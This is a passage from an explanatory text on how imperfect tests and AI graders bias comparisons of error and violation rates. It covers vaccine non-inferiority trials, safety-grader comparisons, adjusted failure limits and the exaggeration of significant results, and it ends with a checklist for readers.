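| 95% | 100% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
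| 95% | 98% | 51.6% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 96.8% | 53.2% | 27.8% |
| 100% | 95% | 97.8% | 51.4% | 26.0% |
| 64% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 94.8% |

Low specificity caused almost all of the shrinkage in the ratio, because false positives pull a ratio towards 1 while missed infections leave it unchanged. When the true risks are 2% and 2.5% and sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the measured risks are about 6.8% and 7.25%. More than two-thirds of the positive results are false, and the ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.07.

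The false positives also make the result look more precise, because the uncertainty in a ratio depends largely on the number of cases, including false ones. In the 2% scenario, a typical trial would yield a ratio of 1.07 with an interval from about 0.98 to 1.15. The whole interval is well below the margin, even though the vaccine carries 25% more risk.

If the same trial instead used a margin of 0.5 points on the difference in risk, the worse vaccine would pass about 4% of the time instead of 96.8%. The true difference is 0.5 points, and it shrinks only to 0.45 because J is 0.9. False positives would now mainly reduce power, by widening the interval. An equally good vaccine would pass about 43% of the time, down from 89% with a perfect test. Vaccine researchers still prefer ratios, because a ratio does not depend on how common the disease is.

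Grint and colleagues anticipate the objection that their result is unsurprising because the trials were planned around the true risks but analysed using the measured ones. They agree that researchers should plan for an imperfect test, but they question whether a test is a valid measure when its false positives are about as common as the infection. They advise against non-inferiority trials with infection as the outcome until a more specific test exists. Their worst case may be plausible, because its figures come from a meta-analysis of real blood tests.

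### Comparisons of rare unsafe behaviour

Safety tests of AI systems often have the same structure. In the earlier example of rare violations, two systems broke a rule in 1% and 2% of their answers, and the grader caught 90% of violations but flagged 5% of harmless answers. Suppose the developer now uses the safer system and will switch to the other if its violation rate is less than 1.5 times the current system's. The grader marks 10,000 answers from each system.

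The replacement breaks the rule twice as often as the system it replaces, but the measured ratio is typically about 1.15, with an interval from roughly 1.03 to 1.27, so the replacement would pass more than 99% of the time. With a perfect grader, it would almost never pass.

Stating the limit as a difference of 0.5 points would reduce the chance of this mistake to about 0.1%, but a replacement exactly as safe as the current system would then pass only about a third of the time. Because of the grader's false alarms, 10,000 answers are too few to support the claim. This is clear from the wide interval on the difference but not from the narrow interval on the ratio.

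If people review every flag and remove the false alarms, the ratio returns to 2 even though the grader still misses a tenth of the violations. Without that review, the difference between the two rates is a safer measure than their ratio, provided the margin is small enough for rare events. A 5-point margin taken from a mathematics benchmark could let a system that breaks the rule in 5% of its answers replace one that does so in 1%.

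### Testing one system against a limit

Sometimes the claim is that a single system's failure rate lies below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* describes how to test this with an imperfect judge. If the judge flags a share c of true failures and a share f of acceptable answers, a limit L on the true failure rate becomes

adjusted limit = f + (c − f) × L

The difference c − f is Youden's J. A failure-rate limit that isn't adjusted for the judge's errors can be too strict or too lenient. If a judge catches 90% of failures (c = 0.9) and flags 10% of acceptable answers (f = 0.1), a 25% limit on the true failure rate becomes a 30% limit on the measured rate, so an evaluator who kept to 25% would reject some acceptable systems. If a judge catches only 60% of failures and flags 2% of acceptable answers, a 10% limit becomes 7.8%. A system with a true failure rate of 12% would then measure about 9% and,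 in a large test, would probably pass the unadjusted 10% limit.

The method then lowers the cut-off to allow for sampling uncertainty. In the earlier example, with a 25% limit, 100 human-labelled answers and 10,000 judged answers, the cut-off falls from 30% to about 25%. A system then needs a true failure rate of about 19% to have an even chance of passing. If the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, 24% would be enough. The paper calls the loss from having to estimate them the "oracle gap". With the 100 human labels alone, the system would need a rate of about 18%, so the 10,000 judged answers add very little.

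The paper also proves when the judge helps. With many labels and verdicts, and a true failure rate R, the judge-based test has more power than the human labels alone if

J² > [L² × c(1 − c) / R + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f) / (1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

For the judge above, J² is 0.64. The right-hand side is 0.57 if the system's true failure rate is 20% and 0.76 if it is 15%. The judge therefore helps when the rate is 20%, but the human labels do better alone when it is 15%.

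In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the method kept the risk of passing a bad system at about the intended 5%. It did better than using human labels alone when the judge was good. Variants of prediction-powered inference usually had more power, but no practical method matched a test that used the judge's exact error rates.

A very low limit on violations is hard to test with a judge that raises false alarms. Suppose the limit is 1% and the judge catches 90% of violations but flags 5% of harmless answers. It would flag 5.85% of answers from a system at the limit and 5% from a perfectly safe one. If the false-alarm rate is estimated from 1,000 labelled harmless answers, a system passes only if the judge flags less than about 4.7% of its answers, so even a system that never breaks the rule would usually fail. Human labels would make the test easier. If people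 found no violations in 1,000 random answers, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%.

### When a noisy comparison exaggerates

Grading errors shrink differences only on average, so a single measured lead does not necessarily understate the true one. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, simulated 500 studies in which researchers missed 5% of the people exposed to a risk but never counted an unexposed person as exposed. The average risk ratio barely changed, from 1.99 to 1.98, but in 46% of the studies the ratio was higher than it would have been with correct data.

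Grading errors are more likely to raise the measured difference by chance when the grader is accurate, because they then shrink it only slightly on average. In the running example with 1,000 shared items, grading errors raise A's measured lead in about 23% of tests when Se and Sp are 0.9, and in about 41% when they are 0.99, though the errors are much smaller in the second case. Jurek and colleagues criticise the certainty in a 1958 paper that equal errors would have masked an association in one particular study.

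Selecting significant results makes exaggeration much more likely, because an estimate must lie about two standard errors from zero to be significant, and standard errors are large in a noisy study. Gelman (2017), in *What does not kill my statistical significance makes it stronger*, criticises the idea that an effect must be strong if it reached significance despite noisy data. The economist James Heckman had made this argument about early childhood programmes, writing that small samples work "against finding any effects". In one very noisy study Gelman discusses, any significant estimate would have been at least nine times the size of the true effect, with a 24% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

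Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman argued in *Measurement error and the replication crisis* (2017) that measurement error itself can add to the exaggeration. Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023) objects that their simulation selected results that were significant with the noisy measure, whether or not they were significant with the perfect one. In a rerun where two laboratories each published only their own significant correlations, the one with the better measure reported the larger correlation 51% of the time. For differences not divided by a standard deviation, however, the rerun supported Loken and Gelman. The noisier measure gave the larger estimate in 90% of the cases where both measures gave significant results.

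Grading errors both shrink pass-rate differences and add noise, so these differences can behave either way. With separate sets of 100 items, a lead in the running example must reach about 13 points to be significant, with or without grading errors. With 100 shared items, it must reach 7.5 points with a perfect grader and 10.3 points with the imperfect one. The next table shows A's average lead in the paired tests where A is significantly ahead. The true lead is 5 points.

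| Shared items | Perfect grader | Se = Sp = 0.9 | Se = Sp = 0.9, divided by J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| 463 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| 1,346 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

With 100 items, a significant lead is on average more than twice the true lead, and dividing by J to undo the shrinking raises it to more than three times the true lead. The correction is right on average over all tests, but not over the significant ones alone. Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend a "design analysis" to reveal this problem. The researcher uses outside information to choose a plausible true effect, then calculates how much significant results would exaggerate that effect and how often they would have the wrong sign.

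A noisy grader also makes a significant lead less likely to be real, because grading errors that affect both systems equally lower a test's power but leave its false alarm rate at 5%. Suppose a developer tries many changes to a system, of which one in ten adds 5 points and the rest do nothing. On 463 shared items, about 22% of the significant improvements would be false alarms with a perfect grader, and about 37% with the imperfect one. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* (Burstyn, Yang and Schnatter, 2014) describes the same effect in studies that search for causes of disease, though in one scenario the typical share of false findings rose only from 21% to 25%.

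### Questions to ask about a published comparison

A reader can put the following questions to any comparison based on an imperfect grader, whether it reports a lead or a tie.

| Question | What a reader can't conclude without an answer |
|---|---|
| What were the grader's sensitivity and specificity on these items? | How large the true difference is. A measured gap of 1 point could mean a true gap of 1.25 points (J = 0.8) or 5 points (J = 0.2). |
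| Did the researchers estimate the error rates separately for each system? | Which system is better, unless the measured lead is larger than any plausible false lead. |
| Who supplied the trusted labels, and could they share the grader's mistakes? | That the reported error rates are right. |
| What is the 95% interval for the difference after correction? | That the systems are equally good. A non-significant result alone shows only that the test did not detect a difference. |
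| What margin did the researchers use, when did they choose it, and did they adjust it for J? | That the new system is "no worse" in any sense that matters to the reader. |
| If failures are rare, how many of the flagged answers were false alarms? | That a ratio close to 1 means the systems are equally safe. |
| How many items were there, and what difference could the test detect? | Whether a tie was likely whatever the truth, or whether a significant lead is probably an exaggeration. |
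| How many systems, benchmarks and graders did the researchers try? | That the published result is typical of what they found. |
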